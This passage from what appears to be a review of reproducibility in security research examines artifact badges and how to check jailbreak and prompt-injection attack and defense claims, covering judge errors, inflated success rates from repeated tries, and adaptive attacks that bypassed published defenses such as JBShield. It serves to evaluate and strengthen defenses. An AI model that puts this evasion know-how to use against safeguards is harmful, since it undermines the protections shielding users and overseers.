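The test also covered only whether code was available, and later papers have overstated its result both against and in favor of artifact evaluation. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite the study as finding "no statistically significant improvement in artifact availability or functionality" and use this to argue that conferences should demand signed, tamper-evident records of experiments. But Olszewski and colleagues never tested functionality this way. They noticed that artifacts submitted to the USENIX committee worked more often than the others, though they had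 too few to run a statistical test. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite the same study as showing that artifact evaluation improves reproducibility, which also claims more than the study showed.

#### Reviewed and unreviewed artifacts

By 2025 the Florida group had enough data to compare reviewed artifacts with unreviewed ones from the same conference. At ACSAC, reviewed artifacts were more likely to run, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ranged from 18 points worse to 27 points better, so review may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

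Olszewski and colleagues think the difference lies in how the committees worked. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month corresponding with authors, who could fix problems and resubmit, while WiSec's evaluators judged artifacts as submitted. This explanation is sensible, since a committee that can't ask for repairs has little chance of improving anything. The data fit it but don't establish it. The estimated gap is about 26 points in ACSAC's favor, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 points in WiSec's favor to 59 in ACSAC's.

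A bigger problem is the selection effect that arises because authors decided for themselves whether to enter review. Suppose that, with or without review, 60% of artifacts from authors who keep tidy code would run for a stranger, but only 10% of those from careless authors would. If all the tidy authors and none of the careless ones enter review, reviewed artifacts will run six times as often as unreviewed ones, even though review made no difference.

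Nobody knows how much of ACSAC's advantage comes from selection. In the last two years of the study, over 90% of its available artifacts went through review, which reduces self-selection. But it also leaves very few unreviewed artifacts for comparison, and authors who stay out of a nearly universal process may be unusual.

Selection also affects badge statistics. At EuroSys, authors chose whether to take part and which badges to seek. D'Elia and colleagues report that the conference awarded 161 Available, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced badges from 2021 to 2025. About 75% of papers that applied for the Reproduced badge received it, excluding 2023, when overlong experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging kept numbers down. The rate is 47% when measured against the 161 artifacts with the Available badge, and about 28% when measured against all accepted papers. Any of the three could be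 quoted as the conference's reproduction rate, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

According to ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, a compilation of artifact review results, mandates to share artifacts, like the one at USENIX Security, are the most effective way to raise participation. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), however, found mixed results in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, which used an automated tool to find artifact links in close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period, but recent policy changes did not consistently increase it. They did coincide with a move to more stable hosting.

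These findings are compatible because ReproDB counts artifacts that entered a conference's official process, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues counted links in papers. A mandate can bring many artifacts into the official process that researchers would have put on GitHub anyway. Neither count shows whether more of the code works.

#### A trial that would settle it

To remove the selection effect, a conference would have to collect all the artifacts first and then decide by lottery which ones get a full review. A year later, people who didn't know the outcome of the lottery would try to run every artifact under the same rules. Tidy and careless authors would be spread evenly across both groups, apart from chance, so a difference in the results could be attributed to the review. The analysis would have to keep every artifact in its original group, including those that failed review or whose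 authors gave up, because comparing only the badge winners with everyone else would reintroduce the selection effect.

If 40% of artifacts run without review and 55% run with it, the trial would need about 170 artifacts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. USENIX Security collected 394 artifacts in 2025, so one edition of a large conference could supply enough if all its artifacts entered the lottery.

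Authors whose artifacts weren't chosen for review might reasonably object to missing out on a badge. The organizers could review those artifacts later, as long as the trial used the versions from before that review.

An easier option is to keep two copies of every artifact, one as submitted and one from the end of the review, and have outsiders run both. Comparing the results would show how much the exchange between evaluators and authors had fixed. It would miss the work authors do before submitting because they expect a review, which may account for much of the benefit. Organizers could start doing this at the next edition with almost no extra effort.

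### How badged artifacts hold up

Whether an artifact with a badge will still work depends on the badge, and the outlook is most encouraging for availability.

*A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) looked at 3,650 articles from software engineering and programming language conferences. Among articles that linked to an artifact, 0.4% of those with the Available badge had no working link, compared with 9.7% of those without it. Review itself seems to have made little difference to whether links worked, since among articles without the badge, 91% of the reviewed artifacts and 90% of the others still had a working link.

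Whether a link still worked depended on where the authors had stored the files. About 1% of links to the long-term archives that the badge requires were broken, compared with 23% of links to university and other institutional websites. This is one of the few findings with a fairly clear cause, and it supports the archive requirement.

A working artifact link may not lead to code. Rani and Rossow tried to download 1,916 artifacts from papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. They obtained 1,892, but 504 of these contained no source code, only files such as datasets, documents and models.

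As part of the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues checked whether badged code still ran. They followed the instructions provided with 19 papers that had gone through artifact review at USENIX Security in 2022, and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from software packages that had changed and from files that the committee could open but the public could not.

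Their later study covered more artifacts over a longer period. Among artifacts from ACSAC or WiSec, about two-thirds of those with a Reproduced badge ran, as did about half of those with a Functional badge. About 15% of artifacts that had never gone through review ran. Reviewed artifacts did better, as one would hope, but the selection effect applies here too. The numbers are also uncertain, because the study counts just 22 Reproduced badges at the two conferences from 2017 to 2023, while *Security Conferences* lists 87 for ACSAC alone. That page has problems too, such as listing 42 Reproduced badges for 38 artifacts in 2023.

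The most detailed test of the Reproduced badge is *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026), by Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson. They took 97 artifacts with the badge from ACSAC and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), some from 2020 and some from a recent year. They approached each artifact as a later researcher would, using the published instructions, online search and AI tools without contacting the authors, and generally allowed an hour for each.

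Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, found that twelve artifacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts, and another 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers would not have available. Of the remaining 62 artifacts, 43 ran within the hour, but only 23 were easy, taking less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts had stopped working just four months after their evaluation.

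Of the badged artifacts, 44% ran, the same share as in the 2023 study, where most of the code had never been reviewed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, so the match doesn't show that the badge is worthless. The 2023 figure excludes papers whose code the team could not find, and excluding the 12 missing or incomplete artifacts here would raise the rate to 51%. The samples also differ in age, subject and hardware. The 44% shows how quickly badged code becomes hard to use, but measuring what review added would require unreviewed artifacts from the same conferences and years.

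Mirkovic and colleagues did not check whether the 43 working artifacts still gave the published results, so the share that would reproduce today is probably lower. A badge shows that someone once obtained the results on a particular system, so readers of an attack paper have reason to check the badge's date.

Mirkovic and Balenson blame the decay partly on freezing artifacts at publication. Their paper *Living Artifacts* (2026) proposes keeping the published version but letting other researchers maintain and extend linked copies on shared infrastructure. That would help people who want to build on old code, but anyone checking the original result would still need the frozen version, because a maintained copy may behave differently.

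There is little evidence yet that review leads to more reuse. Winter and colleagues searched the articles in their study for links to artifacts that unrelated authors had made. They found links to 48 reviewed artifacts and 40 unreviewed ones, but only 61 articles linked to the reviewed artifacts, while 138 linked to the unreviewed ones. Reviewed artifacts had longer instructions, averaging about 1,400 words against 650 in two samples of 100, and their authors updated them somewhat more after publication. Both differences could easily come from the kind of author who submits artifacts for review.

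After allowing for article length and open access, Winter and colleagues found no general increase in citations for papers with artifacts, whether or not they had a badge. Citations affect researchers' careers, but a researcher who spends a week preparing code for others can't count on getting more of them.

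## Checking an attack claim

People who repeat a published jailbreak experiment usually get a success rate within ten percentage points of the original. The rate is harder to interpret, because the same attack can score nearly 100% with one judge and nearly zero with another, and its score rises with more tries per request.

### Repeating 30 published attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated 30 jailbreaks from papers published between October 2023 and December 2025. AI agents did most of the work. One planned how to implement each attack, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line. The agents could read the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. They never ran the original code, so this was closer to replication than to artifact evaluation. The team then tested each attack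 on the same model and requests as the original paper, and used the same judge where practical.

On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this average hides larger misses in opposite directions that cancel out. One attack came in 16 points low and another 20 points high. Ignoring direction, the average miss was 5.7 points, and 12 of the 30 attacks missed by more than five. Of the 30 attacks, 23 would count as reproduced under the tolerance Olszewski and colleagues used in their 2025 study (10% of the published figure), but only 16 would under the 5% tolerance of their earlier study.

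The 30 attacks may be easier to repeat than most, because Fang and colleagues considered only papers that used AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two popular lists of harmful requests. Papers whose authors write their own requests probably leave more for an outsider to guess. The team also repeated only one result from each paper, on one model.

The team repaired only attacks that scored too low, which raised the average. When an attack scored more than ten points below its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and repaired the program, and the team kept the repaired version only if it scored at least as high as before. The average shortfall of the six attacks that went through this process fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. The team made no similar corrections to the four attacks that ended up more than ten points too high. Without the repairs, the overall average would have been one or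 two points below the published rates.

Fixing a program that gives the wrong answer is ordinary debugging, and artifact committees let authors do it. But if people debug only when the result is too low, they will miss errors that make an attack look too strong. The attack that came in 20 points high did so partly because the agents' version retried more persistently when the model refused or gave an unusable answer. This changed the experiment, and the procedure did not flag it.

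The same study supports requiring code. For five of the attacks, the team compared agents given only the paper with agents also given the original code. The average attack success rate was 66.5% with the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, the difference between the two conditions was 48.6 points. The team chose these five partly because they had done unusually well in the main experiment, which exaggerates the benefit of having code. But the full set shows a similar pattern. The eight attacks without code averaged about 4.5 points below their published rates, and the 22 with code averaged about two points above. Jailbreak papers evidently leave out details that matter, such as default settings and what the program does after a failed attempt.

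### Small settings and bugs

Two competent teams with the same code can get different success rates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one well-known attack on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the template that formats a conversation for the model, the numerical precision of the model's weights, and the filter that discards unusable prompts. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. An evaluator who expected 85% and got 71% would be outside a 10% tolerance, even though both setups were reasonable.

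Outright bugs can matter even more. In a test on Llama 2, an older model, a program succeeded 63% of the time when it failed to allow for one invisible spacing character, and 91% of the time once corrected. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox from Beyer's group at the Technical University of Munich, fixes several errors of this kind in earlier software and reports that the corrections produced up to 28% more successes on some models, with the model, requests and attack unchanged.

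Other bugs make an attack look more effective than it is. Some programs count prompts that a user could never send, because no typed text would reach the model in that form. In 94% of 3,000 test runs, older filters let through at least a few of these prompts. An attack that depends on one would reproduce in the original software but fail on a real chatbot.

Reruns can also give different results when nobody has changed anything. Researchers often generate responses in batches to save time, and with common software this changes the responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the responses generated in batches matched those generated singly, even with the model's randomness switched off. *AdversariaLLM* raises the match rate to 71%. Some conversation templates also insert the current date, so the model receives a slightly different prompt every day. Its toolbox therefore saves the exact input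 at every step.

An evaluator whose rerun does not reproduce the published attack success rate should ask for the record of the original inputs before deciding that the claim has failed, because a rerun with different inputs is a different experiment.

### One attack, three judges

Reproducing an attack's success rate doesn't settle what the rate measures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 50 requests from AdvBench. It scored the responses with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, given the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT,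 a benchmark that measures whether a response would be useful.

| Attack family | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unmodified requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attacks ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses to these attacks and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

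Neither judge is consistently stricter than the other, so readers can't correct for leniency by discounting one judge's scores. In the table, the classifier gave the translation attacks 60 points more than the StrongREJECT instructions did, but gave the persuasion attacks 46 points less.

The experiment has limits. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their models and computers and did not try to match the original papers' scores. They ran the full experiment once and claim no statistical significance. When an attack produced several responses, the judges didn't always score the same one. Nobody has checked the third judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either. Still, the same family got 144 successes out of 150 from one judge and four from another, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size.

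Keyword matching used to be common because it costs almost nothing. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that it was the second most popular way to judge whether an attack had succeeded. In one of their tests on human-labeled responses, a widely copied list of refusal phrases caught 94% of the real successes, but 47% of the responses it counted as successes were failures. An old paper that relied on such a list may have greatly overstated its attack's success rate.

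### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT as judges

Many newer papers take their judge from one of three benchmarks, each of which also supplies a list of harmful requests. HarmBench uses a language model fine-tuned to decide whether a response is an example of a described harmful behavior. JailbreakBench gives a general-purpose language model written instructions and asks for a yes-or-no verdict.

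StrongREJECT splits the verdict into parts. The judge first decides whether the model refused, in which case the score is zero. Otherwise it rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. The combined score is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 gets 0.625, and one with ratings of 2 and 3 gets 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues both counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A convincing response can still be wrong, so even this judge doesn't establish that the answer would work.

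*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled responses. StrongREJECT's method matched the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. HarmBench's judge matched 88.3% of the first set and was just behind StrongREJECT on the second. JailbreakBench's method did worse on both. The best results, 92.3% and 95.2%, came from JADES, a newer method that breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JADES's developers also built one of the two sets, which may have helped it. Mu used the same general-purpose model for every method that needed one, so the results describe the methods and may not carry over to the versions that other papers used.

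Agreement percentages like these can make a judge look better than it is. Humans had labeled 73 of the 330 responses in the second set as successful, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's method agreed on 85.5%. Mu's other figures imply that the method counted 85 successes, but 30 of those were false and it missed 18 real ones. Its total was close to the human one because these errors nearly canceled out. The same could be true of any judge when a paper reports only that its overall success rate resembled the human rate.

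Judges can also err mostly in one direction, and the direction varies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organization FAR.AI, checked its judge against human labels on 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so on balance it made attacks look weaker than they were. The labelers rechecked only the responses on which they and the judge had disagreed, which tends to raise agreement. By contrast, *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a human audit in which every mistake found was a failed attack counted as a success.

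### When a judge's mistakes spoil a comparison

A flawed judge can still rank two attacks correctly, provided that it makes similar mistakes on both. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

A paper that gives only its judge's overall accuracy hasn't shown that its comparison between models is fair, because the judge may make different kinds of errors on each model. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. On the first model, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so it reports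 46%. The first model looks 14 points easier to break, although the two are equally vulnerable.

An automated judge's errors can distort a comparison between models. Beyer and colleagues reexamined OpenAI's results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels in the same paper's appendix put the two models at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had been wrong about Claude more often. Beyer's team read the automated figures off a chart, so they are approximate, and OpenAI had larger internal tests that supported its conclusion. But rerunning the public test with the automated judge would have confirmed a difference that the human labels did not support.

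Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models, producing about 5.27 million responses, and scored them with both HarmBench's judge and a small model trained to apply StrongREJECT's criteria. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower attack success rates, as they expected from its stricter definition, but the gap varied a lot, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Without human labels, they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

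*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to test for this with modest effort. One person labeled 250 responses spread across the four conditions being compared, with extra weight on borderline cases. The judge agreed with these labels only 80% of the time, but using human labels instead would have moved the four success rates by between 1.6 and 7.2 points and would not have changed the direction of any of the study's main comparisons. Labels from one annotator are limited evidence, but this is the right check, and it can support a comparison even when the judge is mediocre.

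### Counting the tries

A paper that allows many responses per request usually counts the request as a success if any of them passes. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 90, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. The paper could therefore truthfully report a 60% success rate for an attack that fails in 99 out of 100 attempts.

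The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. If half of them have a 2% chance per try and the rest never succeed, the average chance per try is still 1%, but the expected success rate after 90 tries is 42%. A reviewer needs the results for each request, not just the average, to convert a one-try rate into a 90-try rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a flaw in a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack drew 392 responses for each request and kept the best, while the established attack drew one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new attack may be better, but the comparison gives little reason to think so.

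Repeating a request may be enough to get a high success rate without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness setting high. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier study of the same requests and model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the earlier study used about 50 tries for its attacks and only one for the unmodified requests, which may have made the attacks look much more powerful than they were.

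Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with the default randomness setting. When they sent each of their 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 once, all three judges scored every response as a failure. After 100 tries per request, keyword matching counted 100% of the requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the StrongREJECT instructions 50%. A team member who read the responses put the figure at about 42%, using admittedly subjective criteria. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent.

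This is a safety problem, because a determined user can ask again. However, it isn't evidence that a new attack technique works, and a paper has to separate its effect from the technique's before attributing a high success rate to the technique.

The number of tries can also change which attack scores higher. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues on the model Vicuna, a rewriting attack scored 64% and a fictional-scenario attack 32%, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request and the other only one. When the team limited both to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack 66%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

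Comparing attacks at the same number of responses can be unfair, because some attacks do a lot of computing before they query the model. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records queries, running time and computation, and measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling responses. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. A graph of success rate against budget is better still, because readers can choose the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

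### How judge errors add up

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge mistakes 2% of failed responses for successes, which would be a good result by the standards of the studies above, and an attack that never works gets 50 tries at each request. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a given request is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A committee that reran the experiment would measure about the same success rate and could award the Reproduced badge to an attack that never works.

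In practice the figure would probably be lower, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses. If its mistakes always fell on the same few requests, the reported rate would stay near 2%. Nobody can tell where in that range a paper falls without looking at the responses. The FAR.AI leaderboard is much less exposed to this problem, even though its judge has a similar error rate of 2.3%. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area, and scattered mistakes won't reach that threshold.

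Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose new attacks check about 100 responses by hand. That is enough to catch a judge that is badly wrong, but too few to validate the judge for an attack that gets 50 tries. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 failed responses, its error rate on such responses could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if errors are independent, the judge has a 78% chance of marking at least one of 50 failed tries as a success.

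A better approach for these attacks is to read the response behind every reported success. An experiment with 50 requests has at most 50 such responses, which one person can read in an afternoon. This won't find successes that the judge missed, but it removes the false ones that inflate the rate. Beyer and colleagues also recommend screening for false successes, particularly when an attack gets many tries.

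### How far 50 requests can go

Even with a perfect judge, a small set of requests gives an imprecise estimate of an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 14 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. Beyer and colleagues give a similar example with 150 requests, where 75 successes give a range of 41.7% to 58.3%. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 385 requests, more than many popular lists contain.

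The difference between two attacks' success rates is less certain than either rate alone. If one attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests and another on 32 of a different 50, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the second attack may not be better. Testing both on the same requests usually helps, because researchers can then compare the results request by request. To allow this, authors need to keep the result for each request.

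These margins account only for chance in which requests were on the list, not for variation between runs. Drawing 100 responses per request reduces neither source of uncertainty, since all the responses come from the same requests and the same run.

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons not to require larger sets of requests. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per request, so requiring 400 requests would shut out many university groups. A set of 50 is enough to detect a large effect. Machine learning has also often progressed despite poor measurements, as image generation did with a metric that many researchers criticized. These are good reasons to publish small studies, but they don't justify ranking two attacks on a difference of a few points, so a reviewer can accept the study while rejecting the ranking.

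### The reviewer's checks, in order

The checks below are ordered from those that need only careful reading to those that may need new experiments. The Reproduced badge covers very few of them.

1. Find the definition of success. The paper should state what a response must contain to count, where the score threshold lies, and whether the percentage refers to requests or to individual responses. The reviewer then needs to find the code that calculates the percentage and see whether it does the same thing. The badge covers half of this check: it shows that the code produces the number, but evaluators can award it without asking whether the code and the paper define success in the same way.

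2. Compare the response budgets. For each attack in a comparison, the authors should report the maximum number of responses per request, the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and any calls to other models. If the budgets differ, the reviewer can ask for the rates at a common one. Authors can often calculate these without new experiments if they saved every response in order, including failed calls and retries. The badge doesn't cover this.

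3. Look for human labels on the paper's own responses. An earlier validation of the judge doesn't carry over if the authors have changed the model behind it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out about their own StrongREJECT judge. The labels should cover each attack and each target model separately. More than one labeler is better: *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used three and settled disagreements by majority vote, following the procedure that JailbreakBench's developers had used. The reviewer should also ask whether the attack used the same judge to choose its prompts, since it may then have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The badge covers the labels only if the authors listed the validation among their claims.

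4. Score the saved responses again with a different judge. This needs no access to the target model, so it works even if the provider has since withdrawn it. JudgeZoo, a companion to *AdversariaLLM*, offers 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users whose settings depart from the originals. If the attacks change places under a second reasonable judge, the paper can't claim that one is better without explaining why its own judge is the right one. Evaluators for a badge normally run only the judge that came with the artifact.

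5. Run the unmodified requests with the same budget as the attack. A single try is useful as well, because it shows which requests the model would have answered anyway. In the earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined, models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests at the first attempt. The comparison at the full budget shows how much the attack adds to plain persistence. The badge covers this only if the authors ran the baseline and listed it as a claim.

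If the authors have saved the target model's responses, the first four checks need no new ones. The fifth check needs new responses unless the authors have already run the baseline, but a reviewer can ask them to run it during the review.

An attack paper that fails one of these checks may still describe a real weakness. The reviewer can often fix the problem by asking for a narrower claim, such as "for 32 of these 50 requests, HarmBench's judge accepted at least one of 25 responses."

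## Checking a defense claim

A defense paper's results can reproduce exactly even if the defense is weak, because the artifact contains only the attacks its authors chose.

JBShield, a jailbreak defense presented at USENIX Security 2025, monitors a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak and adjusts that activity so that the model refuses. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) listed three main claims for artifact evaluators, including that the defense cut the success rate of attacks from 61% to 2% across five models. An evaluator can check this claim in about two hours of computing by running a script on prompts the authors supplied, 50 for each of nine known attacks.

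The paper also reported that an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of JBShield, never succeeded. This result would matter more to anyone thinking of deploying the defense, but it wasn't among the three claims, so an evaluator could have correctly confirmed the drop to 2% without examining it. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the paper did not describe the attack in detail, and its code was not public. *Revisiting JBShield* also presents a new adaptive attack that evades JBShield's detector.

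### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, with changes too small for a person to notice. The standard attack calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error (the gradient), makes a small change in that direction, and repeats.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that their authors argued would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness. This made the standard attack fail, but adversarial examples still existed, and a different search could find them. The team defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

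One of the seven defenses converted pixel colors into a coarser code before classifying the image. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure using the same attack, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%. A classifier with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images) and no color code kept about 50%. Adding the color code had therefore made the classifier easier to fool, even though the reported 80% was reproducible.

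The two defenses that didn't obscure the gradient both used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their claimed accuracy.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a checklist for writing or reviewing defense papers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. According to the checklist, authors should state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, assume the attacker understands the defense, try as hard as possible to break it, and release the code and trained model. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as a pass/fail test, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the best defenses don't.

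In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that testing had improved, with the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rising from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defenses and got past all of them.

| | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
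| Defenses examined | 9, from ICLR | 13, from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| Circumvented | 6 fully, 1 partially | All 13, though not always down to zero accuracy |
| Original authors had tried adaptive attacks | About a third | Almost all |
| Code | Complete and public for 4 | Public or available on request for all |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. It does show that authors can attempt an adaptive attack and still do it badly. Defense authors commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have beaten all 13, so a committee can't run one standard attack on every submission. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final, successful attack, so Tramèr's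 team wrote up its reasoning for each defense, from the first reading onward, as a guide for others.

Flawed evaluations still passed peer review. In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted SABRE, a defense that supposedly made image classifiers three times as robust as the best earlier work. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the result to a bug in the evaluation code. After he changed one line, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. A committee that reran the original script would have repeated the error.

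*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

### Defenses for language models

Researchers who moved on to defending language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection often went back to weaker tests, such as fixed lists of old attack prompts. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads on a user's behalf. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defenses against these threats. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

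Some researchers now test their own defenses against an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt, as in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). Others have moved the protection out of the model and into software that limits what an AI agent can do. This is sensible because a model that follows an injected instruction still can't send money if the software blocks the transfer. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers were still testing these newer defenses on attacks chosen in advance, so the low attack success rates they reported deserve the same doubt as the earlier ones.

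*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an adaptive attacker. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the task was to protect a few secrets planted in the system, and a program can look for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize every dangerous answer. The result is therefore good evidence that this kind of filter can protect known secrets, but weak evidence about jailbreaks.

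### What a reviewer can run

Reviewers can reject the claim that a defense is robust without breaking the defense. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to an error in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer can show that the attack used in the evaluation was too weak to support its conclusion.

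The reviewer should first rerun the reported attacks on both the defended model and the unprotected one. If an attack fails on the unprotected model, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works.

Zimmermann and colleagues developed a stricter version of this control for image classifiers. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with one trained to misclassify certain slightly altered images. Every test image now has at least one adversarial example within the permitted amount of change, and the evaluator checks whether the attack from the defense's original evaluation finds one. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an attack may find the planted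 weakness and miss a natural one. For a jailbreak defense, a reviewer could try a cruder test, such as weakening the safeguard and checking that the paper's adaptive attack then gets through.

An attack with more steps, more information or more freedom to alter the input should do at least as well as a restricted one. If it does worse, something is probably wrong with the attack. In the ICLR paper that proposed the color-coding defense, attackers without access to the model cut its accuracy to 67%, while attackers with full access cut it only to 80%. In SABRE's paper, the protected classifier was 83.57% accurate on a speech dataset when nobody attacked it and 95.68% accurate under one of the attacks. Reviewers could have caught both problems without running any code.

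Language models need a slightly different check. If a paper counts a request as broken once any response succeeds, the success rate within a single run can't fall with more tries. The reviewer should compare separate runs and check whether the rate is still rising at the largest budget. If it is, the published rate understates what an attacker could achieve with more tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. Both figures are accurate, but a paper that reported only the first would make the model look much more robust.

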